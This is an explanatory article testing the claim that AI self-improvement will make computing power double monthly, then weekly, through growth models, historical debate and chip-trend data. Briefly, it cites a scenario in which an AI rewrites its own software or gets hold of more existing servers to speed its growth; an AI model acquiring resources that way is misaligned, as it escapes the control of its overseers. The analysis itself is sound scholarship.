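# Computing power doubling every month, then every week: the claim, the evidence and the speed of institutions

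## The claim and the ways of measuring computing power

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI. Forecasts of one often rely on the argument that computing power used to double about every two years, but will double every month, and then every week, once AI systems help to design the chips, build the data centres and write the software. On this argument, AI will pass human ability before anyone can respond.

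The worry is that faster doubling would leave institutions too little time to respond. Suppose AI systems need a thousand times their current computing power to match people at some kind of work. That is about ten doublings. At one doubling every two years, it takes twenty years, long enough for laws, schools and companies to adjust, perhaps more than once. At one doubling a month it takes ten months, and at one a week, ten weeks.

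*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, uses a scheme that divides claims like this one into three parts: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the acceleration will end in a break in human history. The claim that computing power will double every month, then every week, is ambiguous about the quantity, because "computing power" can mean at least five things, and their doubling times differ widely.

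### Where the claim comes from

The wording "every month, then every week" has no identifiable author. The most similar published text is *Jolting AI*, a short post on David Orban's website about the growth of computing power for AI between 2012 and 2018. It ends with the question of whether the doubling time will become "a few weeks, a few hours". The post contains little explanation of how this would happen, beyond a prediction that AI systems will use quantum computers to design more powerful versions of themselves.

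The idea behind the claim is much older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

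Good gave no doubling times, and none follow from his argument, which leaves open how long each machine takes to design the next. If good ideas become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, each step takes longer than the last. Good did guess that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, one costing twice as much could, "fairly probably", be ultraintelligent. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

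Later writers added timescales. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gave date ranges for a list of milestones, placing self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", but did not say how short. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into The Singularity*, which he announced to a mailing list in November 1996, described computing speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. He was more cautious in the later *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he denied that giving Intel's engineers far faster computers would bring doublings every 1.8 months. The economist Robin Hanson used a different approach to arrive at a doubling time of a week to a month, but for the output of a whole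 economy rather than computing power.

### Doubling times and kinds of growth

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity multiplies by *g* over a year of steady growth, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes straight from the definition. After *T* months the quantity has multiplied by *g* to the power *T*/12; set that equal to 2, take logarithms, and solve for *T*. Going the other way, *g* is 2 to the power 12/*T*.

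| Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 years |
| 1.6 times | about 18 months |
| 2.5 times | about 9 months |
| 5 times | about 5 months |
| about 11 times | 3.5 months |
| 4,096 times | 1 month |
| about 4.5 × 10^15 times | 1 week |

Over a year, the weekly doubling in the last two rows gives about a trillion times as much growth as the monthly doubling, even though a week is roughly a quarter of a month. If someone started with one AI chip and doubled their collection every week, after 52 weeks they would have more than half a million chips for every person alive.

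Growth is exponential if its doubling time is constant, whether that time is a week or a century, so exponential growth can be fast or slow. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) noted on its blog that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Thorstad similarly notes that something growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while something that doubles every two years takes twenty.

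If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. The usual model is hyperbolic growth, in which the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the curve can only describe growth for a limited period. World population is the standard cautionary example. For much of the twentieth century it grew exponentially or even faster, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite in 2026. But the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

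The month-then-week claim asserts both that doubling times will get very short and that they will keep shrinking, and each assertion needs separate evidence. The second requires some feedback from the growing quantity to its own rate of growth. Forecasters who model that feedback often reduce it to a single number, the returns to research, or *r*. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of *r* as the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If AI does the research, so that better output means more research, each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1 and more time when *r* is below 1. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

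### Five quantities with one name

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. AI researchers call the computing power that goes into AI "compute" and count it in these operations.

"Computing power" can mean, first, the speed of one chip, measured in FLOP/s. Most readers think of this speed when they hear of Moore's law, although the law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which is related to speed but not the same. Writers also disagree about the law's doubling time. For roughly the same years, 2012 to 2018, one writer calculates growth by a factor of 12 under Moore's law and another by a factor of about 7, because the first assumes a doubling every 18 months and the second every two years.

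Price-performance is computing speed per dollar. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much has the same price-performance, and a price cut raises it without any change to the chip.

The compute stock is the total capacity of all existing AI chips. Because those chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Factories can double the stock by delivering more chips of an old design. The stock also differs from the capacity that factories add in a quarter. If the stock is 100 units, quarterly deliveries can double from 3 to 6 while the stock rises by a few per cent.

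Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model, not the number per second. A developer can raise it by using faster chips or more of them, or by running them for longer.

Effective compute, the last of the five measures, is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as methods need less compute to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's level with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and so has effective compute on the same chips.

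Because factors of this sort multiply, a composite quantity doubles faster than any of its parts. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, in the newsletter Superintelligence, reports a study by the research group Epoch AI in which the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips grew 1.6-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 1.6 for the performance of each chip. Each factor doubles about every 18 months, so total performance doubles about every nine. Similarly, if physical training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold and double about every three months.

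A well-known figure for one of these quantities has been applied to another. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period. AI Impacts repeated the finding in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* but noted that it had not verified the calculations. The finding covers only training compute in selected, well-known results.

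Retellings of OpenAI's figure changed what it was said to measure. *Jolting AI* gives the 300,000-fold increase as growth in the power of the "infrastructure available" for AI, which sounds like the compute stock. *AI is outpacing Moore's Law*, an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, says the performance of AI algorithms seems to have outpaced Moore's law. The article is about a Stanford University report that put the doubling time at 3.4 months. OpenAI's figure measured neither the world's infrastructure nor the performance of algorithms.

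A hypothetical laboratory trains a model on 1,000 chips for one month and, a year later, trains another on 4,000 chips of the same type for three months. Its training compute has risen twelvefold, which is a doubling time of about 3.3 months, a little faster than OpenAI's trend. Yet no chip has become faster, and a dollar buys no more computing than before. If the laboratory rented the extra 3,000 chips from someone who had been using them for weather forecasts, the world's stock of computing power has not grown either. The laboratory can fairly say that its training compute doubled about every 3.3 months, but not that chips doubled in speed at that rate.

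The difference also matters for how far the trend can continue. According to Stanford, training compute doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. But once a single run uses a large share of the chips that exist, training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only if runs last longer, and how long a run can last is also limited. This single acceleration, which came partly from a willingness to use more chips on one job, is weak evidence that the doubling time will shrink to weeks or hours.

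One prominent forecast of algorithmic efficiency has a pace close to that of the claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that hundreds of millions of AGIs (artificial general intelligences, loosely AI systems that can do the intellectual work people do) could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He puts the decade's progress at five or more orders of magnitude, a factor of at least 100,000. That is a doubling about every seven months over ten years, or about every three weeks if it happens in one year. The forecast is about software research, so evidence about how fast factories can make chips bears on its plausibility only indirectly, through the computing power the research would need.

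### Why none of the five is intelligence

All five quantities describe inputs to an AI system. Effective compute comes closest to describing output, since its definition refers to a level of performance, but it only counts the operations an older method would have needed to reach that level, without measuring how good that performance is.

Thorstad shows that computing power can grow much faster than performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years, and it is hard to know what that would mean. Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while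 performance rose roughly in a straight line. CITP makes the same observation about chess.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. In chess, a lead of 400 points on the Elo rating scale corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each time. Thorstad invited defenders of the intelligence explosion to supply a metric that rises exponentially, and wrote in 2022 that no plausible one had appeared. There is now at least one candidate, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR has found that the time horizon doubles in a matter of months. However,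 it measures performance on particular sets of tasks, so a model whose time horizon has doubled is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

The claim would still be cause for concern even if each doubling of compute added only one fixed step of ability. AI would climb one step in two years if compute doubled every two years, and 104 steps if it doubled every week. Ability would not explode in the mathematical sense, but people trying to keep up would hardly notice the difference. How soon AI passed them would depend on how many steps separate it from human ability, which cannot be worked out from a doubling time, however accurate. Good's guess about cost amounted to a single step from ordinary human intellect to ultraintelligence, and he gave no measurement to support it.

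## The mathematics of shrinking doubling times

Yudkowsky opens *Staring Into The Singularity* with the reasoning behind its halving series, and Papworth (2005) reproduced those opening lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In his argument, each doubling of computing speed takes two years of human work. AI systems as capable as people then take over the research, running on the computers they are working to improve. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast and do two years of work in one calendar year. After the second, they do it in six months, and so on without end.

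The doublings take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … months in total. After each doubling, the time left until month 48 equals the length of that doubling, so 12 months remain after the second and six after the third. The total therefore gets arbitrarily close to 48 months but never passes it, and computing speed doubles infinitely often within four years.

| Doubling | Begins after | Takes | Speed when it begins |
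|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 months | 24 months | 1 |
| 2nd | 24 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 3rd | 36 months | 6 months | 4 |
| 4th | 42 months | 3 months | 8 |
| 5th | 45 months | 1.5 months | 16 |
| 6th | 46.5 months | 23 days | 32 |
| 7th | 47.25 months | 11 days | 64 |
| 8th | 47.6 months | under 6 days | 128 |

The first doubling to take less than a month begins after 46.5 months, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The first to take less than a week begins about five weeks later, at 128 times the starting speed, and the speed becomes infinite 11 days after that. Only two doublings take between a week and a month, so there is no real period of monthly doubling. A 128-fold increase is also not large, since computers that kept doubling in speed every two years would reach it in 14 years.

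The series assumes that research speed rises in proportion to computing speed, and that the problems never get harder, so that the eighth doubling takes the same two years of work as the first. If the researchers need experiments, machine tools and factories, the first assumption requires these to speed up as well.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* states this condition openly, in a thought experiment where the researchers, their customers and the rest of the economy all run as software on the chips they produce, with robots that speed up to match. It also replaces the steps of the series with a smooth curve. Let *y* be the time that the researchers have experienced. If computing speed grows exponentially with their experienced time, it equals e^*y* in suitable units. Experienced time passes at that same speed, so

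dy/dt = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

and *y* becomes infinite at time *C*. For a doubling time that starts at two years, *C* is 24 / ln 2, or about 34.6 months. The date is earlier than in the series because the researchers benefit from each small improvement at once, instead of waiting for a full doubling.

Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and he considered what would happen if chip progress stalled for ten years of the researchers' own time. If they were running 64 times as fast as people by then, the stall would last about eight weeks of calendar time, so even a long pause would barely delay the date. A permanent stop is different, and in the comments below the essay he granted that a loop of this kind can stick "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded.

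### The debate of 1998

Economists and programmers on a mailing list had attacked the series long before that. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but objected to its first assumption. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the computation that goes into hardware research, he argued, it should have risen with the number of hardware researchers. He thought it had not done so over the previous half century, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would double the pace, or that many of them could have achieved much in 1700.

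Sullivan (1998), another member of the list, pointed out that engineers already used each chip to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could build current chips without the earlier ones. This loop had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that the series was an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that the scenario was not plausible, since nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. But he still regarded it as a minimum, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. Hanson answered that a scenario that might be far too optimistic in other respects could not be a lower bound. He was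 right, because leaving out factors that would speed up growth does not make an estimate conservative if it also leaves out factors that would slow growth.

The starting date was also uncertain. The version Hanson quoted had computers reaching human equivalence around 2035 at the old rate of progress, while the lines Papworth copied in 2005 give 2021. Neither date affects the series, which begins only once AI systems can do the research.

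### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff derived the same kind of infinity in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. His model concerns price-performance and includes the money spent on machines.

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people together with machines of equal ability. At the start there are only people, and *c* = 1. Let *x* be the computing power per dollar, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the amount spent on AI computers each year. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The model has two equations:

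dc/dt = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/dt = *Ac*

The first means that the community grows by the number of machine researchers the money buys. The second makes the growth rate of price-performance proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubled price-performance every four years, which sets *A* at ln 2 / 4, or 0.1733. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, *c* is 2 and a doubling takes two years.

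To solve the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = *Acx* and divide it by the first. Time drops out:

dx/dc = *Ac*/*R*, so *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*)

Putting this value of *x* back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

The *c*² term makes growth explosive. In ordinary exponential growth the right-hand side would rise in proportion to *c*, but here doubling a large community quadruples the rate at which it grows. The time until *c* becomes infinite is the integral of dc / [*R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2] from *c* = 1 to infinity. When 2*R*/*A* is greater than 1, this time is 2 arctan(*q*)/(*Aq*), where *q*² = 2*R*/*A* − 1. When 2*R*/*A* is less than 1, it is ln[(1 + *p*)/(1 − *p*)]/(*Ap*), where *p*² = 1 − 2*R*/*A*.

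| Yearly spending, *R* | Years to infinity as Solomonoff printed them | Years to infinity by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

The printed figures are all off by five to seven weeks. Solomonoff showed no working, so the source of the error is unclear, but it doesn't affect the argument. Spending matters surprisingly little in the table. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait for the infinity less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper, so a small budget buys more every year.

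Solomonoff also put dates on the model. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. At the rate of progress he assumed, that would fall to $100 million in 2025, which he used as the model's starting point. Spending $10 million a year corresponds to *R* = 0.1, which puts the infinity about 11 years later, in 2036.

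He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that an infinity in science usually indicates that the equations stop being valid as they approach that point. The weak part of his own equations, he thought, was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for the ones not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

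He did consider it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, bringing a severe case of "future shock". By his second equation, price-performance would then be doubling every 4/100 of a year, or about every two weeks. But in the model *c* reaches 100 only six weeks before it becomes infinite. If the equations fail near the infinity, as he warned, his hundredfold forecast comes from the least reliable part of the curve.

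The doubling time at that moment also depends on which quantity is measured. Price-performance (*x*) doubles every two weeks, while the research community (*c*) doubles only about every four weeks, because *x* rises with the square of *c*.

### A general model

In both models research never gets harder. Economists who study innovation often use a formula that allows for it:

growth rate = *k* × (research input)^λ × (technology level)^(−β)

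The constant *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research scales with effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work or queue for the same equipment. Solomonoff suspected that λ would be above 1 for machines, although he did not use the symbol. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that the parts of one large machine, unlike human scientists, can share all their information, so a machine *n* times the size would do much more than *n* times the science.

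The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the problems get harder. If β is 0, they don't get harder. If β is 1, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve halves each time the technology level doubles.

Now let AI do the research, so that research input rises in proportion to the technology level. The two powers combine:

growth rate = *k* × (technology level)^(λ − β)

Each doubling of the technology multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β) and divides the doubling time by the same number. If λ is greater than β, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and the doubling times add up to a finite total, as in Yudkowsky's series. If the two are equal, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last. The technology still improves without limit, but more slowly than any exponential.

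The returns to research, *r*, equal λ/β, so the three cases correspond to *r* above, equal to and below 1. To see why this ratio matches the earlier definition, suppose research input doubles at regular intervals, so that cumulative input does too. The technology can grow at a steady rate only if (research input)^λ and (technology level)^β rise by the same factor. Each doubling of the input multiplies the first by 2^λ, so the technology level has to double λ/β times to multiply the second by the same amount.

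With a starting doubling time of nine months, a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, goes as follows:

| λ − β | *r* | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 1 | 49 months | about 2 months |
| 0 | 1 | 90 months | 9 months |
| −0.2 | below 1 | 195 months | 36 months |

Growth in the middle row can still be dramatic if the doubling time is short enough. *Why AI may not foom* models the growth rate of an AI's intelligence as its hardware multiplied by the ease of finding improvements, and the doubling time could be minutes or years. CITP rejects faster-than-exponential growth and notes that computing power has grown roughly ten-billion-fold, at 60% a year, without fundamentally changing human existence.

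Returns can also be far worse than in the bottom row. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which *w* units of work on self-improvement yield a gain of only log(*w*). With natural logarithms, a million units yield about 13.8. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the gain by about one part in a million, which leaves almost nothing to reinvest.

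Yudkowsky's original series has λ = 1 and β = 0, which makes *r* infinite, the value most favourable to an explosion. Hanson's objection implies that this value is wrong. If the number of hardware researchers rose for decades while the doubling time stayed the same, then in this model only a β above 0 could have cancelled out the extra effort. Sullivan's example is harder to interpret. Growth could have stayed exponential because the problems got harder exactly as fast as the engineers' computers got better, or because computers were too small a part of the research for their speed to matter much. Algebra alone can't distinguish these explanations, so forecasters rely on values of *r* measured separately for chips and for software.

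### From nine months to one week

Even an accurate value of *r* does not give a date. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives a related example, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach an average of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

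The reactor's multiplication factor is not the same as *r*, because a factor above 1 produces only exponential growth. But in AI, as in a reactor, the speed of growth depends on how long each loop takes as well as the size of the gain. In the paper's "intelligence explosion" scenario, an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more existing servers, so it can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

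For a worked example, take a technology that doubles every nine months at first, the pace that Epoch AI found for the leading AI supercomputers, and let λ − β be 0.2. This could mean λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so that *r* is 1.25. After *n* doublings, the doubling time is

9 × 2^(−0.2*n*) months

It takes five doublings to cut the doubling time in half. A week is about 1/39 of nine months, so shortening the doubling time from nine months to a week takes about 26 doublings (2^(0.2*n*) = 39, where *n* is the number of doublings).

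If the growth rate rises continuously, the technology level becomes infinite after 9 / (0.2 × ln 2) = 64.9 months. The doubling time falls linearly from nine months at the start to zero at that date. One week is 1/39 of nine months, so the doubling time reaches one week after 64.9 × (1 − 1/39) months, or about 63.

| | Yudkowsky's case, continuous version | λ − β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the start | 24 months | 9 months |
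| Doubling time reaches a month | after 33 months, at 24 times the starting level | after 58 months, at 59,000 times |
| Doubling time reaches a week | after 34 months, at 104 times | after 63 months, at about 90 million times |
| Infinity | after 34.6 months | after 64.9 months |

The second case starts with much faster growth but takes nearly twice as long to reach weekly doublings. The two cases differ even more in how far the technology has to improve. The first requires a hundredfold improvement, well within what the computer industry has achieved before. The second requires a 90-million-fold improvement in little more than five years, which is almost three times the factor by which transistor counts grew in fifty. λ and β would have to stay constant throughout, with no shortage of materials, electricity or ideas slowing progress. When λ − β is small, there are therefore many more chances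 for the trend to break down before the doubling time reaches a week.

In general, dividing the doubling time by *F* requires the technology level to rise by a factor of *F*^(1/(λ − β)). In Yudkowsky's case that factor is *F*. With λ − β at 0.2 it is *F*^5, so going from monthly to weekly doubling takes a 1,550-fold improvement. In Solomonoff's model λ − β is effectively 0.5 near the end, because the research community grows only as the square root of price-performance, and the same step takes a 19-fold improvement.

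If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, *r* is still 1.25 but λ − β is only 0.1. The doubling time now takes about ten and a half years to fall from nine months to a week, over 53 doublings that multiply the technology level by roughly 8 × 10^15. The value of *r* alone therefore can't distinguish this case from the faster one, and early growth can't easily do so either. After a year and a half, the doubling time would have fallen from nine months to about 6.5 months in the faster case and 7.8 in the slower one, and measurements of computing trends are rarely precise enough to show the difference.

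### Faster minds and better minds

In Yudkowsky's series, the quantity that grows is the speed at which minds run. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), distinguished a speed explosion, in which the same minds run on ever faster hardware, from an intelligence explosion, in which the minds become more capable. He also asked how each would look to the minds inside the computers and to people outside, who remain at their ordinary speed.

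A speed explosion would seem uneventful to those inside it. The researchers in Yudkowsky's series experience one doubling every two years, as computer engineers always did. They have lived through seven doublings in 14 years of their own time when the first doubling to take less than a week of outside time begins. They would notice only that everything outside had become slow. According to *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a citizen of such a world would "just see the planets slow down again in the sky".

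An outside observer would see the work arrive faster and faster. At 128 times human speed, a year's research takes less than three days. If a person needs a day to answer a question, the researchers wait more than four months of their own time for the reply, and before long they would have little reason to ask. Yet people could have produced each result themselves, given enough time. In a mailing-list discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge said much the same about human minds copied into computers and sped up. The copies "would not become much greater within themselves", although to the outside world they would be superhuman in a way.

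In an intelligence explosion, extra time would not let people catch up. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares people with chimpanzees, whose skulls have about a quarter of the capacity of a human skull. A chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a person does in one. An outside observer would see solutions that no person could have reached at any speed, and might not be able to check them. Hal Finney, in the same discussion as Vinge, thought that people might still predict a few things about such minds, just as a butterfly understands nothing about human beings but avoids them by treating them as large animals.

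The observer could not always tell which explosion was under way. A proof that would have taken mathematicians a thousand years might come from better minds, or from ordinary ones that had run for a thousand years of their own time. Knowing the computing speed would help. In the halving series, the researchers have had only 14 years of their own time when the first doubling that takes less than a week begins, so a thousand years' worth of progress by then would have to come from more researchers or better ones. But if the improvement was in the software, an intelligence explosion could happen on computers whose speed was not changing, and the hardware's doubling time would not reveal it.

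## How fast chips have improved

Yudkowsky began his halving series with computing speed doubling every two years, and Solomonoff began his model with price-performance doubling every four years. Both figures were guesses at what people had achieved without help from AI. The sixty-year record of chip-making is long enough to check them and to show whether doubling times have been shrinking, as the claim of monthly, then weekly, doubling requires.

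### Moore's law and its revisions

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components (transistors, resistors and so on) on the chips with the lowest cost per component. The number had doubled every year, and Moore extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to about 65,000 in 1975. His graph had only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The End of Moore's Law* that the first, from 1959, was a single component, not an integrated circuit. Moore said in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, that the industry had tracked his curve "better than I ever could have imagined".

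Brooks explains why such long runs of doublings were possible. Components lie flat on the chip, so a factory that makes every line 29% narrower can fit twice as many components into the same area. After 25 such steps, the lines are about 5,800 times narrower and the chip holds 33 million times as many components. Digital circuits still work with such small components because they only need to detect whether a signal is there, however small. Brooks compares shrinking the signal to repeatedly halving a pile of sand until a single grain is left.

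Moore, by then at Intel, first revised his forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), predicting slower growth. He split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them 32 times denser. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly ways of wasting less space between components, and thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. The other two factors multiply to 640 over 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that the doubling time would be about two years by the end of the decade.

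The "18 months" in many accounts of Moore's law refers to the performance of chips, not the number of transistors. According to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*, the Intel executive David House reasoned in 1975 that if the number of transistors doubled every two years, performance would double about every 18 months. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so performance benefits from both their number and their speed. Moore told Scientific American "I never said 18 months", and he credited House with the figure in a conference speech. eWeek's report of the speech made the usual mistake of applying the figure to the number of transistors. In the speech, Moore expected transistor density to double only every three years.

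Moore also called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to keep up with it to remain competitive. Brooks describes how makers of memory chips knew years ahead when customers would expect the next size, and even agreed on when to let the schedule slip a little. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people praised the law as "the only stable ruler" for companies, given how it had performed. In an industry like this, a steady doubling time may reflect how much companies were willing to spend to keep to the schedule more than how easy the next improvement was to find.

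### Why clock speeds stopped rising

House's second factor, faster switching, stopped contributing in the mid-2000s. A processor works in time with a clock, and for decades each generation of chips had a faster one. Engineers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM had worked out in the 1970s.

The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

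capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

where capacitance measures the charge it has to move at a given voltage. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension, and the voltage, by a factor *k*. The capacitance also falls by *k*, and the clock can run *k* times faster. Power per transistor therefore changes by (1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k*, which is 1/*k*². But *k*² times as many transistors now fit into each square millimetre, so the heat per square millimetre is the same as before. Under Dennard's rule, faster and denser chips run no hotter.

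If transistors shrink and the clock speeds up but the voltage cannot fall, power per transistor stays constant. The same area holds *k*² times as many transistors, so each doubling of density doubles the heat per square millimetre. Keeping the clock speed unchanged limits the increase in heat to a factor of *k*, or about 41% for each doubling of density.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two reasons why the rule failed. Engineers found it hard to lower the voltage much below one volt, and the insulating layer in each transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. The web page *Dennard scaling* adds that a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch at all. It dates the breakdown to around 2006, with the first signs in one of Intel's Pentium 4 processors in 2004. The Shape of Code dates the end of rising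 clock frequencies to 2007.

The problem had been building for longer than that. Horowitz (2014) points out that engineers had lowered voltages more slowly than Dennard's rule required and, to improve performance, had raised clock frequencies faster than it allowed. Some of the speed gains in those years therefore made chips hotter, which could not go on indefinitely.

Transistors kept shrinking after 2007, but chip makers used them mainly to do more operations at the same time. This suited graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and it suited AI, which consists largely of such arithmetic. Programs whose steps must run one after another gained much less. In Yudkowsky's series, each researcher thinks faster after every doubling, but parallel hardware speeds up a single researcher only if its thinking can be divided among more circuits.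 Otherwise, it only lets more researchers run at once.

### Measured doubling times for AI chips

For the chips used in AI, the most complete measurements come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.32 times | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit arithmetic | chips released 2016–2025 | 1.36 times | 2.3 years |
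| Speed per chip in machine learning | since 2015 | 1.6 times | about 18 months |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 1.4 times | about 2 years |

The first row is from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers graphics chips of all kinds and concludes that a doubling time below two years or above three is implausible for those 15 years. The second is the current figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026. For 24 types of AI chip, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers had paid for them, adjusted for inflation.

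The drop in doubling time from 2.5 years to 1.7 is weak evidence of acceleration. The newer series covers only 12 quarters, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. It also weights each chip by sales, so it rises when customers switch to a better chip that was already available. Progress within those three years was very uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by 6% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 12 years. Then most spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. Measuring from mid-2024 therefore gives a doubling time of about one year, but that figure reflects a single change of product.

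Prices also affect the figure. The H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025 without any change to the chip, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while prices in general rose. Google's and Amazon's chips look especially good value in these data, partly because Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay to have them made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit.

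Energy efficiency, the amount of computation per watt, has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. A later overview, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, although growth of 40% a year means doubling in about 2.1 years. By the overview's figures, Nvidia's B200 (2024) performs about three times as many operations per watt as its A100 (2020), a doubling every two and a half years. On any of these figures, efficiency improves about as fast as price-performance, so a dollar spent on AI chips still adds roughly the same electricity demand. Physics also sets an eventual limit on computation per watt.

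### How number formats raise the figures

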